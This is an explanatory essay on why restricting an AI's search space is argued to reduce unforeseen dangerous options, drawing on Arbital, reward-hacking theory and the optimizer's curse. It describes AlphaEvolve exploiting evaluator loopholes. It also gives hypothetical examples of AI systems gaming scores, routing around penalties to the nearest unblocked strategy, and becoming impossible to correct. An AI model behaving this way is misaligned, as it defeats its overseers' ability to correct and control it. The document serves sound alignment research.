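# Why a narrower search is argued to leave fewer unforeseen dangerous options

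## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Many AI systems plan by searching. They generate possible actions, estimate the outcome of each, score them and carry out the one that scores highest. Designers choose a scoring method that they expect to rank a good action highest. But they cannot check every action the system might consider, so a harmful one that nobody thought of may score higher than the one they had in mind. One proposed precaution is to narrow the search so that the system considers fewer options or reasons about fewer subjects, which is meant to leave fewer dangerous options that the designers failed to foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out most of this argument between 2015 and 2017, much of it on Arbital, a reference website where he wrote about AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people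 want.

### Planning as a search for a high score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Planning programs fit this definition, and so does the training of a neural network, which searches through possible settings of the network's internal numbers. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because the only search was done by the person who designed it. Most image-recognition networks are like the bottle cap, since a search produced them but they run none themselves. The argument for narrowing therefore covers planners and training processes, but only some finished networks. Designers can hardly narrow a search they do not know about,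 and Hubinger and colleagues say that training may produce a network that runs a search its programmers never intended.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for finding mathematical objects, illustrates the parts of a search. A language model writes variations on computer programs, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the better programs become the starting point for the next round. A typical problem is to find a network of 50 points with as many connections as possible and no closed loops of three or four points. The score is the number of connections, less a penalty for any forbidden loop. In the system's usual mode, each program is itself a search method with a fixed time budget, perhaps 100 seconds, in which it may try millions of candidates. The designers write the evaluator and see the winners, but almost everything in between goes unseen.

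Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some evaluators could not test a condition everywhere, such as whether a function stays positive, so they tested it only at separate points. A function can pass that check and still be negative between the points. The system exploited such loopholes, and the remedy was a better evaluator. Nothing dangerous happened, but the case shows that a strong enough search can find the cases where a score does not track what people want, even if it usually does. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, makes a similar distinction for AI systems that do research in general. The true quality of a piece of work, which nobody can compute in practice, differs from the evaluator's score,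 which the system actually optimizes. Akhbari calls this difference the proxy-quality gap.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* supplies a notation for what can go wrong. Let $U$ be the score and $V$ what the designers actually want. Let $\Pi_N$ be the set of options that the designers considered and $\Pi_M$ the option space, the usually larger set that the AI searches. The designers go through $\Pi_N$ and find that one option, $\pi_1$, has the highest expected score. They also judge that $\pi_1$ is good by the standard of $V$, and conclude that an AI which maximizes $U$ will do $\pi_1$. Their conclusion fails if $\Pi_M$ contains an option $\pi_0$ that they never considered, for which

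$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] \quad \text{while} \quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$ is the expected score if the AI follows option $\pi$, and $\ll$ means "is much less than". The intended option is $\pi_1$, and $\pi_0$ is a dangerous winner if it does harm.

The failure comes from the mismatch between $\Pi_N$, the options the designers thought of, and $\Pi_M$, the options the AI searches. It can happen even if the designers made no mistake about the options in $\Pi_N$ and the AI made no mistake at all, because $\pi_0$ really does score higher. Designers can reduce the mismatch by thinking of more options, which enlarges $\Pi_N$, or by having the AI search fewer, which shrinks $\Pi_M$. The case for narrowing the search rests on the belief that, for most problems of any importance, thinking of more options will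 never be enough.

### Why designers cannot list the options

Tic-tac-toe on paper can be solved by thinking alone. If rotations and reflections of the board count as the same, the game has 765 positions and 26,830 possible games. People can work through all of them, and they know that good play on both sides ends in a draw. So no AI, however intelligent, can beat a person who knows the basic strategies. Chess has roughly $10^{44}$ legal positions, far too many for anyone to examine, but its rules still support a few guarantees, such as that a bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one.

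A domain is *rich* if it is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and if what they know about how it works does not let them rule out a given outcome with certainty. Richness depends on who is doing the checking, so a domain that is rich for humans might not be rich for a more capable mind.

Chess is only half rich by this test if we consider just the board, but fully rich when played in a real room with an opponent and a referee. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some ways to win such a game that the rulebook does not cover: annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, drugging them, switching pieces while they look away, paying off the referees, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. In the notation above, let $U$ be 1 if the official record shows a win. The designers consider legal moves ($\Pi_N$)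 and expect strong play ($\pi_1$). If $\Pi_M$ includes everything someone in the room could do, switching the pieces may be a more reliable way to get the same record.

The list is far-fetched, and a program that can only print legal moves and has no model of its opponent will do none of these things. This supports narrowing, since such a program is narrow. Arbital also concedes that a physical connection does not by itself create an option. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the moon, but no AI could plausibly use that pull. The real world is rich because it contains so many connections that a planner could use, and people have no way to count them.

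An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. The usual cause is superior skill. A person who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also allows for an AI that is less capable than people overall and still surprises them, because it searches a part of a rich domain that they handle badly. Most stories about algorithms that do unexpected things are of this kind, and AlphaEvolve's loopholes fit it well. The problem can therefore arise before AI is superhuman.

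In a stronger version of this idea, people would not recognize a winning strategy even if they saw it. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house and is shown a drawing of an air conditioner. Without knowing the physics behind it, they would not see it as a solution. If an AI's plans were like that, human review before the AI acted would give little protection, and the remaining option would be to keep such plans out of the search.

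Arbital cautions that even a tic-tac-toe program could have options beyond the nine squares, because it runs on a physical machine. For example, it could have a way to make its circuits work as a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Arbital therefore proposes a rule of thumb that designers treat any superintelligence as having at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable, unless its options are no more complicated than those of a machine that reports whether mathematical statements have proofs. The fraction is not based on a calculation and serves only to show where designers should put the burden of proof.

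### Three meanings of "narrower"

Proposals to narrow an AI restrict quite different things, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

An *action limit* restricts what a system may do or output. The standard example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, possibly from a restricted set. Some research on oracles tries to restrict the possible answers so much that the domain becomes narrow from the system's own point of view. The proof-checking machine is the extreme case because it can report that a proof exists and do little else to the world.

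A *domain limit* restricts the subjects that a system may model or draw on when it plans. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that never models human or other minds in more detail than its designers have approved. It could still understand materials and machines extremely well, perhaps well enough to invent new technology, but it would lack the detailed model of its programmers that it would need to manipulate them.

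An *effort limit* restricts how many options a system examines, or how hard it tries to raise its score. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, someone asks an AI to paint one car pink, hoping it will paint one car and stop. A modest goal does not guarantee this. If the score is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still outranks a plan with a 0.999 chance, so the AI always has some reason to put more effort into making success certain. If the AI may instead accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success, it can stop early but doesn't have to, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance also qualifies. An effort limit therefore has to govern how the AI chooses among plans as well as what counts as success.

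None of these limits implies the others. An oracle limited to yes-or-no answers can still reason about the person who will read them. The behaviorist genie can still design a dangerous machine. On mild optimization, Arbital acknowledges that an AI that merely avoids trying hard might find an easy plan that happens to be catastrophic.

Today's AI research agents already work under two of the three limits, those on action and effort. In Akhbari's scheme, every agent has a set of permitted operations, which limits its actions. The supervising agent in Glia, one of the systems Akhbari describes, has no permitted operations. Every task also has a budget in tokens, money, time or operation calls, which limits effort. None of the scheme's eight components directly restricts the subjects an agent may reason about. The closest things to a domain limit are the choices of what material an agent starts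 with and which sources it may consult.

Designers can also limit a system with either an allowlist, which names what it may do or think about and excludes the rest, or a blocklist, which names what is off limits and permits the rest. Arbital favours allowlists as a response to unforeseen options. The definition of a rich domain explains why, since somebody has to think of a strategy before it can go on a blocklist.

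### Where the argument comes from

The idea of narrowing grew out of a proposal about what sort of AI to build. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can work across the whole range of human tasks.) The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named this type a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. A sovereign would presumably make itself as capable as it could. A task-directed AI needs only enough power for its tasks, which makes it possible to limit the system. Arbital estimates that building a task-directed AI instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

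In comments on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed a variant of the task-directed AI that consults its users only occasionally and otherwise acts on its predictions of what they would say. He argued that if the predictions are accurate, the variant is about as safe as the original and avoids its serious drawback of involving a person in every medium- or long-term decision. Yudkowsky (2015) replied that the equivalence holds only "so long as nothing goes wrong", since someone who has not actually seen the last 99 questions may answer the next one differently from someone who has. The underlying disagreement was about how hard it is to predict people well enough for safety. Yudkowsky's personal judgement was that a sovereign would more likely than not be much harder to build than a cautious task-directed AI.

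By February 2017 Arbital's *Limited AGI* had turned the idea into a maxim, "don't run the search", rather than run it and make sure the right answer comes back. That October, Yudkowsky's *Minimality principle* gave the more general reason. When people build the first sufficiently advanced AI, every bit of extra power adds a bit of danger, so they should choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the machine. That may not be the plan with the fewest risky-looking physical steps. The example is a system that could search every domain it knows for strategies to reach a goal. If such a search is dangerous but sometimes necessary, the system should normally plan within a single domain. Searches across all domains should be rare, visible to the programmers and run only with their explicit permission, and operators should check the results before the system goes any further.

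Yudkowsky later put these ideas into a work of fiction, as a list of about fifteen design principles for a "Bounded Thing", a system with a single task or type of task. He announced the project in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, and the list was reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. "Domaining" keeps most searches inside one subject, so that a system doesn't reason about its operators while working out how to build a molecular tool. "Mild optimization" has every part of the system stop at adequate solutions. Several principles exist partly in case others fail, so a domain limit was never meant to be the only safeguard.

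Arbital makes a claim for narrowing that is just as modest, that giving an AI limited tasks might "reduce or meliorate, though not by itself eliminate" unforeseen maxima, its term for high-scoring options like $\pi_0$. In the same passage, three things shrink together: the score $U$, the part of $V$ that bears on the task, and the space of policies the AI searches. Any benefit might come mostly from the simpler score, with the smaller search adding little, so the argument about search needs separate support.

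### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky did not set the argument out as a proof. Put into steps, it needs five premises.

1. **The danger comes from harmful options that outscore the intended one and that the designers did not foresee.** This leaves out any harm that the intended option does itself, and any harm that the designers foresaw and accepted.

2. **A smaller option space holds fewer of these options.** Much depends on what the limit removes. If it cuts only options that the designers had already considered, every surprise is still there.

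3. **Designers can build a search that stays inside the smaller space.** Arbital sees a difficulty for domain limits in particular. A general AI has no separate module for thinking about cars and another for planes, so designers cannot simply turn one of them down.

4. **The smaller space still contains a solution worth having.** A commenter on the behaviorist genie thought it would be "shocking" if anyone accepted so large a loss of ability for the sake of safety. Restriction does not always cost ability, however. Georgiev and colleagues got more general formulas out of AlphaEvolve when they showed it earlier solutions for small cases only.

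5. **The restriction does not raise risk by another route.** Arbital names one such route itself. A task-directed AI does what its users order, so it goes on tempting them to misuse it for as long as they have it.

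## Three ways a search finds options its designers missed

Arbital describes three patterns that fit the first premise. An *unforeseen maximum* is a high-scoring option, like $\pi_0$, that the designers missed. *Edge instantiation* means that the winning option tends to be an extreme and unnatural case of what people asked for. In the *nearest unblocked strategy* pattern, designers forbid a bad option and the search moves to the most similar option that the prohibition fails to cover.

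One option can fit all three patterns, and Arbital treats edge instantiation as a special case of the unforeseen maximum. Distinguishing the patterns still matters because a limit that works well against one may do little against another.

### Unforeseen maximum: the compression goal

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to keep improving how well it compresses what it observes. Compressing data means finding a shorter description from which the original can be recovered. Scientists do this when they replace long tables of measurements with a few laws, and Schmidhuber argued that art also involves compression. He expected an AI with this goal to do science and make art.

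Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that another option would score much higher. The AI could build a device that encrypts a long row of 1s with a secret key and shows it the result. Encrypted data look random, so the AI cannot shorten them until the device reveals the key. If the message has a million digits and the key has 256, the AI then goes from storing about a million digits to a few hundred, plus the encryption method, which it has to learn only once. The device can then pick a new key and start again.

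In the notation of the previous section, science and art are $\pi_1$, the best option in the set $\Pi_N$ that Schmidhuber considered. The AI's larger set $\Pi_M$ also contains the encrypting device, $\pi_0$. Looks (2010) published a similar objection in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* and credited it to Rayhawk. The objection is that not everything that is interesting by Schmidhuber's definition interests people.

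The example supports only part of the premise. It shows an expert missing an option that takes one sentence to describe. But the device is worthless rather than harmful, and it would become dangerous only if the AI built more of them using resources that people need. Arbital's definition covers both worthless and dangerous options, so a list of unforeseen maxima will include some that are not dangerous.

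Arbital attributes such oversights to people looking for normal and desirable ways to reach a goal, so more thinking of the same kind will add mostly good options to $\Pi_N$. In a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky added that the AI may be searching a different space from its designers as well as a larger one. This complicates the case for narrowing, because a small option space offers little protection if it consists mainly of things the designers would never think of.

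Some people also reject the objection after hearing it because the goal they proposed is noble, which Arbital calls the apple pie problem. Once they have heard the objection, the bad option is no longer unforeseen, so the first premise, read strictly, does not cover it, though a limit that removed the option would still work.

Limits on actions and limits on domains should both weaken this pattern, because either can remove $\pi_0$ from the search. An AI that cannot build or order equipment cannot make the device, and one that does not use cryptography in its planning is unlikely to think of it. A limit on effort is less reliable, because the device is a simple idea that even a short search might find.

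### Edge instantiation: the overfilled cauldron

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* borrows an example from the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells a robot to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add four buckets of water and shut down. If the robot's score rises with the amount of water in contact with the inside of the cauldron, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the robot floods the workshop. The winning plan here is the intended activity carried much too far, unlike the encrypting device, which had nothing to do with science or art.

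Making the goal pass or fail does not fix this, just as it did not help with the pink car, because a plan that is more certain to succeed still scores higher. If four buckets leave the cauldron full with a probability of 0.999, the robot could raise that to 0.9999 by building more robots that keep pouring, in case one breaks down or somebody takes water out. If people would count the flood as a loss of 10 points on the same scale, $V$ falls from about 1 to about −9, but $U$ does not include the loss.

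A robot that accepts any plan scoring above a threshold may still choose the flood, because another part of the robot determines which acceptable plan it uses. Arbital gives the example of a component that suggests plans and minimizes the disk space it uses. If "keep pouring" takes less space to store than "add four buckets and shut down", that component may propose the flood, and the rest of the robot will accept it. The robot could also meet its threshold by building a second robot that maximizes the score.

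The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimizes over $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k < n$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

In another of Arbital's examples, Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the subject, suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. If the AI has an amount $M$ of material and each face uses an amount $s$, it can make $N = M/s$ faces. The score depends only on $N$, so the best value of $s is the smallest one possible. Size goes to an extreme because larger faces use material that could make more faces. The colour of the faces may not affect how many can be made, in which case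 maximizing the score doesn't push colour in any direction, so Russell's "often" is an important qualification.

Two replies dispute how general the remark is. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* grants that extremes are likely when a system drives the scored variables to values they would not reach naturally, but suggests that extremes might be less likely if those variables need only take plausible values. The pass/fail cauldron limits this reassurance because, although a full cauldron is ordinary, near-certainty that it will stay full is unusual. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extremes are likely only when the system knows its environment perfectly, which never happens in practice. Ignorance can make a bold plan look risky, but it can also lead a system to do more, as when the robot pours extra water because it is unsure that four buckets will be enough.

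An effort limit is the most direct remedy for edge instantiation, because pushing the score up produces the extremes. As the disk-space example shows, this is difficult because the limit has to hold in every part of the system that ranks plans. Arbital's two main alternatives are to write a score that covers everything people care about or to build an AI that avoids large effects on the world, and it describes both as unsolved.

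Action limits help in a different way. In MIRI's version of the story, a robot that could only choose between a full cauldron and an empty one might do no harm, even with a badly incomplete score. If it can instead carry up to ten buckets, and more water still means a higher score, it will carry all ten and spill whatever does not fit. This is still an extreme option, but it leaves a wet floor instead of the flood the unrestricted robot caused. How much an action limit helps depends on how bad the worst permitted extreme is. A domain limit would help less here, because it could keep the robot from designing other robots, but the robot would still need to reason about pouring water.

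### Nearest unblocked strategy: the happiness goal

The third pattern appears when designers try to repair a score by penalizing the bad options they have found. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. When the programmers make it more capable, it plans to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points from its score for giving anyone heroin. After the next upgrade the AI plans to use cocaine instead, so they penalize every drug on the official list of controlled substances. The AI then plans research into a new drug that isn't on the list.

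With some effort, the programmers define a penalty for forcing a psychoactive drug on anyone. The AI plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign persuading people to take heroin voluntarily. After the programmers penalize all of these plans, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and everything seems fine. It becomes so capable that nobody can change its goal against its will. Then it finds that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

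When the highest-scoring option $X_i$ in round $i$ turns out to be bad, the programmers subtract a penalty $P_i$, so the new score is $U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i$. The next time the option space grows, the highest-scoring option $X_{i+1}$ is a close variant of $X_i$ that $P_i$ just fails to cover. The same thing happens in the cauldron story when the owner forbids the robot to move more than 50 kilograms of material, and the robot stays within the limit by building helpers to pour the rest.

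Arbital expects the pattern to recur under three conditions:

1. The AI selects actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which whatever favoured $X$ also favours options similar to $X$.
2. The domain is rich, so the designers cannot be sure that they have described all the relevant neighbours of $X$. In tic-tac-toe they can be. An AI that is penalized for playing in the centre will not find another square that works almost like the centre, because people can check all nine.
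3. The AI has no exact standard of what is valuable in the domain. A chess program has one, since the rules define which final positions are wins, and so its programmers do not have to correct its idea of a win again and again.

Narrowing the search can remove the second condition, which concerns the option space, but not the third, which concerns the score. A domain limit should do this best, because many of the substitutes in the story come from other subjects. An AI that does not use pharmacology cannot invent a drug, and one that does not model how people form opinions cannot plan much of an advertising campaign. An effort limit is weaker, because the substitute is so close to a plan the AI already has that finding it takes little extra searching. How well an action limit works depends on whether it is a blocklist or an allowlist.

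### Allowlists and blocklists

When an AI gains new options, a blocklist allows them by default, and the search will pick one of them if it scores best. An allowlist excludes each new option until someone approves it.

Blocklists and allowlists also differ in how much designers have to know. Arbital points out that "poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules that do not poison people has an extremely complicated shape. A blocklist has to include every poison, because the search could choose any that it misses, whereas an allowlist of familiar foods can leave out safe molecules as long as everything on it is safe.

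Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* applies this to an AI that makes burritos. A cautious AI would buy ingredients from a shop and cook them rather than build microscopic machines to assemble a burrito, because cooking is more like the ways people usually make burritos and the plans they have already approved. Designers would have to define the allowlist in terms of actual burritos rather than pictures of them, since a poisonous burrito can look exactly like a safe one and a list based on pictures would admit both. Any allowlist also excludes good options that nobody had thought of. Because the AI can still look for the highest score inside a permitted category, an allowlist is a better answer to the third pattern than to edge instantiation.

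Drug law offers a real case that closely resembles Arbital's story. Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, studied drugs detected in deaths in the United Kingdom between 2007 and 2022. Many were new compounds that chemists had designed to imitate banned ones without breaking the law. The synthetic cannabinoid 5F-ADB turned up 50 times in 2018, the year China, a main source of these drugs, brought it under legal control, and 5 times in 2019. Between those two years, detections of three related compounds that China had not yet banned rose from 1 to 22, from 3 to 16 and from 0 to 11.

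In May 2021 China replaced this compound-by-compound approach with a ban on whole chemical families, and synthetic cannabinoids almost disappeared from British deaths the following year. Detections of the most common one fell from 33 to 1. But the ban was still a blocklist, and Rock and colleagues recorded two detections in 2022 of a compound with a chemical linkage it did not cover. *Study of the Metabolic Profiles of “Indazole-3-Carboxamide” and “Isatin Acyl Hydrazone” (OXIZID)* reports that the ban appears to have driven manufacturers to compounds built on different core structures.

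Britain had meanwhile tried something close to an allowlist. Since May 2016 it has been illegal to import, distribute or sell any psychoactive substance that isn't specifically exempt. Shops immediately stopped selling the drugs openly, but detections of 5F-ADB rose from 8 in 2016 to 50 in 2018. Rock and colleagues found that declines in detections followed Chinese laws more closely than British ones, though they ran no formal statistical tests because the laws came so close together. This is probably because the chemists were in China, where the British law did not bind them. An allowlist for an AI would likewise have to govern the search itself. Arbital warns that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for a mathematical procedure, so the case shows that the pattern can occur, but not how often it would occur in machines.

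### Would anyone build such a system?

In comments on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano largely accepted the reasoning but took it as a reason not to build AIs that pursue an explicit, directly written goal. He wrote that a system that maximizes some quantity subject to improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", so he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one. Researchers who dismissed the problem might be expecting other designs. If he is right, better designs would avoid the danger described in the first premise, and narrowing the search would be a safeguard for systems that nobody should build.

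Yudkowsky replied that the problem does not depend on a handwritten goal. He proposed that the real disagreement was whether advanced AIs would "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would, and guessed from Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents that Christiano thought they would not. Such an agent takes the action it expects its overseer to rate most highly. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that a more detailed design would maximize something at some point. Picking the action with the highest predicted rating is itself a search for a maximum, so a flaw in the predictions could have the same effect as a flaw in a written score.

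Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, offers some support for Christiano's expectation. A system could reliably bring about a result through many learned reactions, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, without looking for new ways to get that result. Grace sees no reason to expect strange strategies from such a system. She also argues that if close approximations to maximizers tend to do unwelcome things, customers will have a reason to buy something milder. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She acknowledges that customers' incentive is weaker when the harm falls on others.

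### Do learned systems go to extremes?

Most of Arbital's examples involve goals that a person wrote down. Modern systems learn much of what they do from data, and Grace argues that this changes the kind of mistake to expect. Yudkowsky had argued that omitting a single component, such as boredom, from a description of human values could ruin the result. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might leave it off, but AI systems that have learned from photographs almost never do. If they learn values as well as faces, the remaining errors may be small.

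The comparison with face generators is good evidence about learning but weaker evidence about search. A face generator produces typical faces. A search through all possible images for the one that a judge of faces would score highest might instead return an image that looks nothing like a person. Designers can avoid this problem by using the generator without searching for high scores. That is harder when they want results better than the examples the system learned from, because something then has to select for quality.

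Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, ran this kind of search on reward models. A reward model is a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. The researchers asked ten public reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible one-token answer. (A token is a word or fragment of a word, and each model had between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them.) In one small model, this exhaustive search found nothing alarming among the top-scoring answers, which were words such as "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope".

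Other searches gave stranger results. The researchers had the models rank 7,350 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had also ranked. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, but one put "Sports bra" first and another put the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The models' rankings also matched people's less closely for the 100 items people ranked lowest than for the 100 they ranked highest, which is a problem if the score is meant to keep bad options from winning.

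Longer answers are too numerous to check one by one, so Christian and colleagues used a method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. One of the best answers it found to "What is the best thing ever?" began "Ultimate answer & undervalued" and praised authentic love and imperfections in broken English. It reads like an edge instantiation of a warm reply, with friendliness taken to an extreme at the expense of grammar. This answer is harmless, but the search could not check every answer and may have missed both better and worse ones. Chatbots seldom write like this, partly because developers usually penalize them during training for moving too far from the text they produced before. The study does not establish how the oddities of reward models interact with that penalty.

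## Does a smaller option space hold fewer dangerous winners?

The second premise is that a smaller option space holds fewer dangerous winners, meaning harmful options that outscore the intended one. This is true of sets of options and easy to prove. But a system carries out only the highest-scoring option, and shrinking the space can replace that option with a worse one.

### What a cut can and cannot do

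Let $\Pi$ be the original option space and $\Pi'$ a smaller one inside it, and suppose that both contain the intended option $\pi_1$. Write $D(\Pi)$ for the set of dangerous winners in $\Pi$. Removing some options does not change the scores of the others or the harm they would do, so every dangerous winner in $\Pi'$ was already one in $\Pi$:

$$D(\Pi') = D(\Pi) \cap \Pi' \subseteq D(\Pi).$$

The cut may remove dangerous winners and cannot add any.

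Suppose the system has three options. A is safe and scores 10, B is harmful and scores 9, and C is safe and scores 8. The system chooses A, but if a restriction removes A, it chooses B.

If A was the intended option, the proof does not apply, because the restriction removed A. The designers now have to hope for C, and B has become a dangerous winner. If they instead intended C all along and A was an unforeseen but safe option, the proof applies, and B is the only dangerous winner both before and after the cut. The number of dangerous winners has not gone up, but the outcome has gone from safe to harmful because no remaining option outscores B.

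Removing options can do this damage only if it removes the one the system would otherwise have chosen, which is easy to do by accident. For example, a delivery robot barred from the lift (A) might push through a crowd on the stairs (B) rather than wait for help (C). The effect of a limit therefore depends on which options it removes as well as how many.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied a stricter condition. They call two criteria *hackable* on a set of policies (rules for what to do in each situation) if the criteria rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. Removing policies cannot create such a pair, so if $U$ and $V$ are unhackable on a large set, they are unhackable on every subset of it. In the example above, B and C were already such a pair before the cut, but A's high score kept this from mattering.

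Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, but the score counts only the attic, so it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. The owner would rank them the other way round. If the robot's battery lasts for only one room, the same score becomes safe to use, because the owner doesn't mind which room the robot cleans and the score can no longer rank a worse option above a better one.

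Unhackable pairs of criteria are rare in large sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that over all policies, including partly random ones, two criteria are unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them rates every policy the same. This still holds if designers keep only policies that score close to the best, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, because these smaller sets contain continuous ranges of policies.

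Finite sets of policies are less restrictive, because almost all of them allow a score that ranks the policies differently from $V$ but never contradicts it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a condition in this theorem, but its broader theory, which also covers errors in a system's model of the world, has no matching guarantee. Even where the guarantee holds, it means only that some safe score exists, and the designers may have written a different one. Skalse and colleagues concluded that people must prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or the optimization, though they noted that a hackable score will not always lead to hacking.

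### How much a cut in numbers buys

Suppose that each option independently has a chance $p$ of being a dangerous winner. The chance that none of $N$ options is one is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, the chance is about 1% for 100 options, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. While $Np$ is small, the chance is close to $Np$, so halving the number of options roughly halves it. When $Np$ is large, even a large cut can leave the chance almost unchanged. Going from a million options to 100,000 still leaves it above 99.99%.

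This is a problem for the premise, because narrowing is supposed to help most in rich domains, where the number of options is enormous. To make much difference there, a limit would have to reduce $N$ to around $1/p$, and nobody knows $p$.

Some options are riskier than others. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 options are ordinary plans, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being a dangerous winner, and the other 1,000 are strange plans, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The chance of at least one dangerous winner is 64%. Deleting all the ordinary plans only lowers it to 63%, whereas deleting the strange ones lowers it to 0.9%. Removing a small number of riskier options can therefore reduce the danger far more than removing many safer ones, which is a better argument for allowlists of familiar plans than for small option spaces as such.

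Options are also not independent. If a score leaves out the side effects of one drug, it probably leaves out those of similar drugs too. Suppose the 10,000 options in the first example fall into 100 families of 100, and either all the members of a family are dangerous winners or none are. The chance of having any dangerous winners falls from 63% to 1%, because there are now only 100 independent chances for something to go wrong. The average number of dangerous winners is still one, because each dangerous family adds 100 of them.

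Correlation also affects which options are worth removing. Deleting 99 members of every family removes 99% of the options but leaves the risk unchanged at 1%. Deleting half of the families removes only 50% of the options but halves the risk. This favours domain limits, which can remove whole families, such as every plan that relies on pharmacology, over blocklists that name options one at a time.

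A *covering number* takes this similarity into account by counting the fewest groups of a given width that together include every option. By that measure, a million near-copies of ten plans count as about ten options. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses covering numbers to bound the highest value among many correlated quantities.

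The formula also assumes that a search picks options at random. A program such as AlphaEvolve mostly examines options near those that have already scored well. If dangerous winners are more common there, examining 1,000 options in this way is riskier than examining 1,000 at random.

### Why the winner's score is usually too high

So far, each option either is or isn't a dangerous winner, but in practice scores are wrong by degrees. Suppose each option's score is $U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $V_i$ is its true value and the error $\varepsilon_i$ is zero on average, so every option's score is unbiased. The winning option's score will still be too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

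The proof is short. Let $w$ be the winner and $b$ the option that is really best. The winner's score is at least as high as the score of $b$, which on average equals $V_b$, and $V_b$ is at least as high as the winner's true value:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_w] \ge \mathbb{E}[U_b] = V_b \ge \mathbb{E}[V_w].$$

In other words, an option often wins partly because its error happened to be large and in its favour.

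With three options of equal true value and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is on average 0.85 too high. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.54, and the highest-scoring option is the best one 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports these numbers. The original paper understated the overestimate because of a faulty simulation, giving 0.22 rather than 0.54.

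The curse leads us to overestimate the option we choose, but that doesn't necessarily make it a bad choice. When the three options are equally good, for example, no other choice would have been better, even though the disappointment is at its largest. The size of the error still matters for safety, because a harmful option can outscore a good one only if its error is large enough to cover the difference in value.

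The largest error grows slowly with the number of options. With standard normal errors, its expected value is about 1.5 for 10 options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that for $N$ options, this expected value never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ and approaches it as $N$ grows. Throwing out 900 of 1,000 options therefore reduces the expected largest error by only about 0.7 standard deviations.

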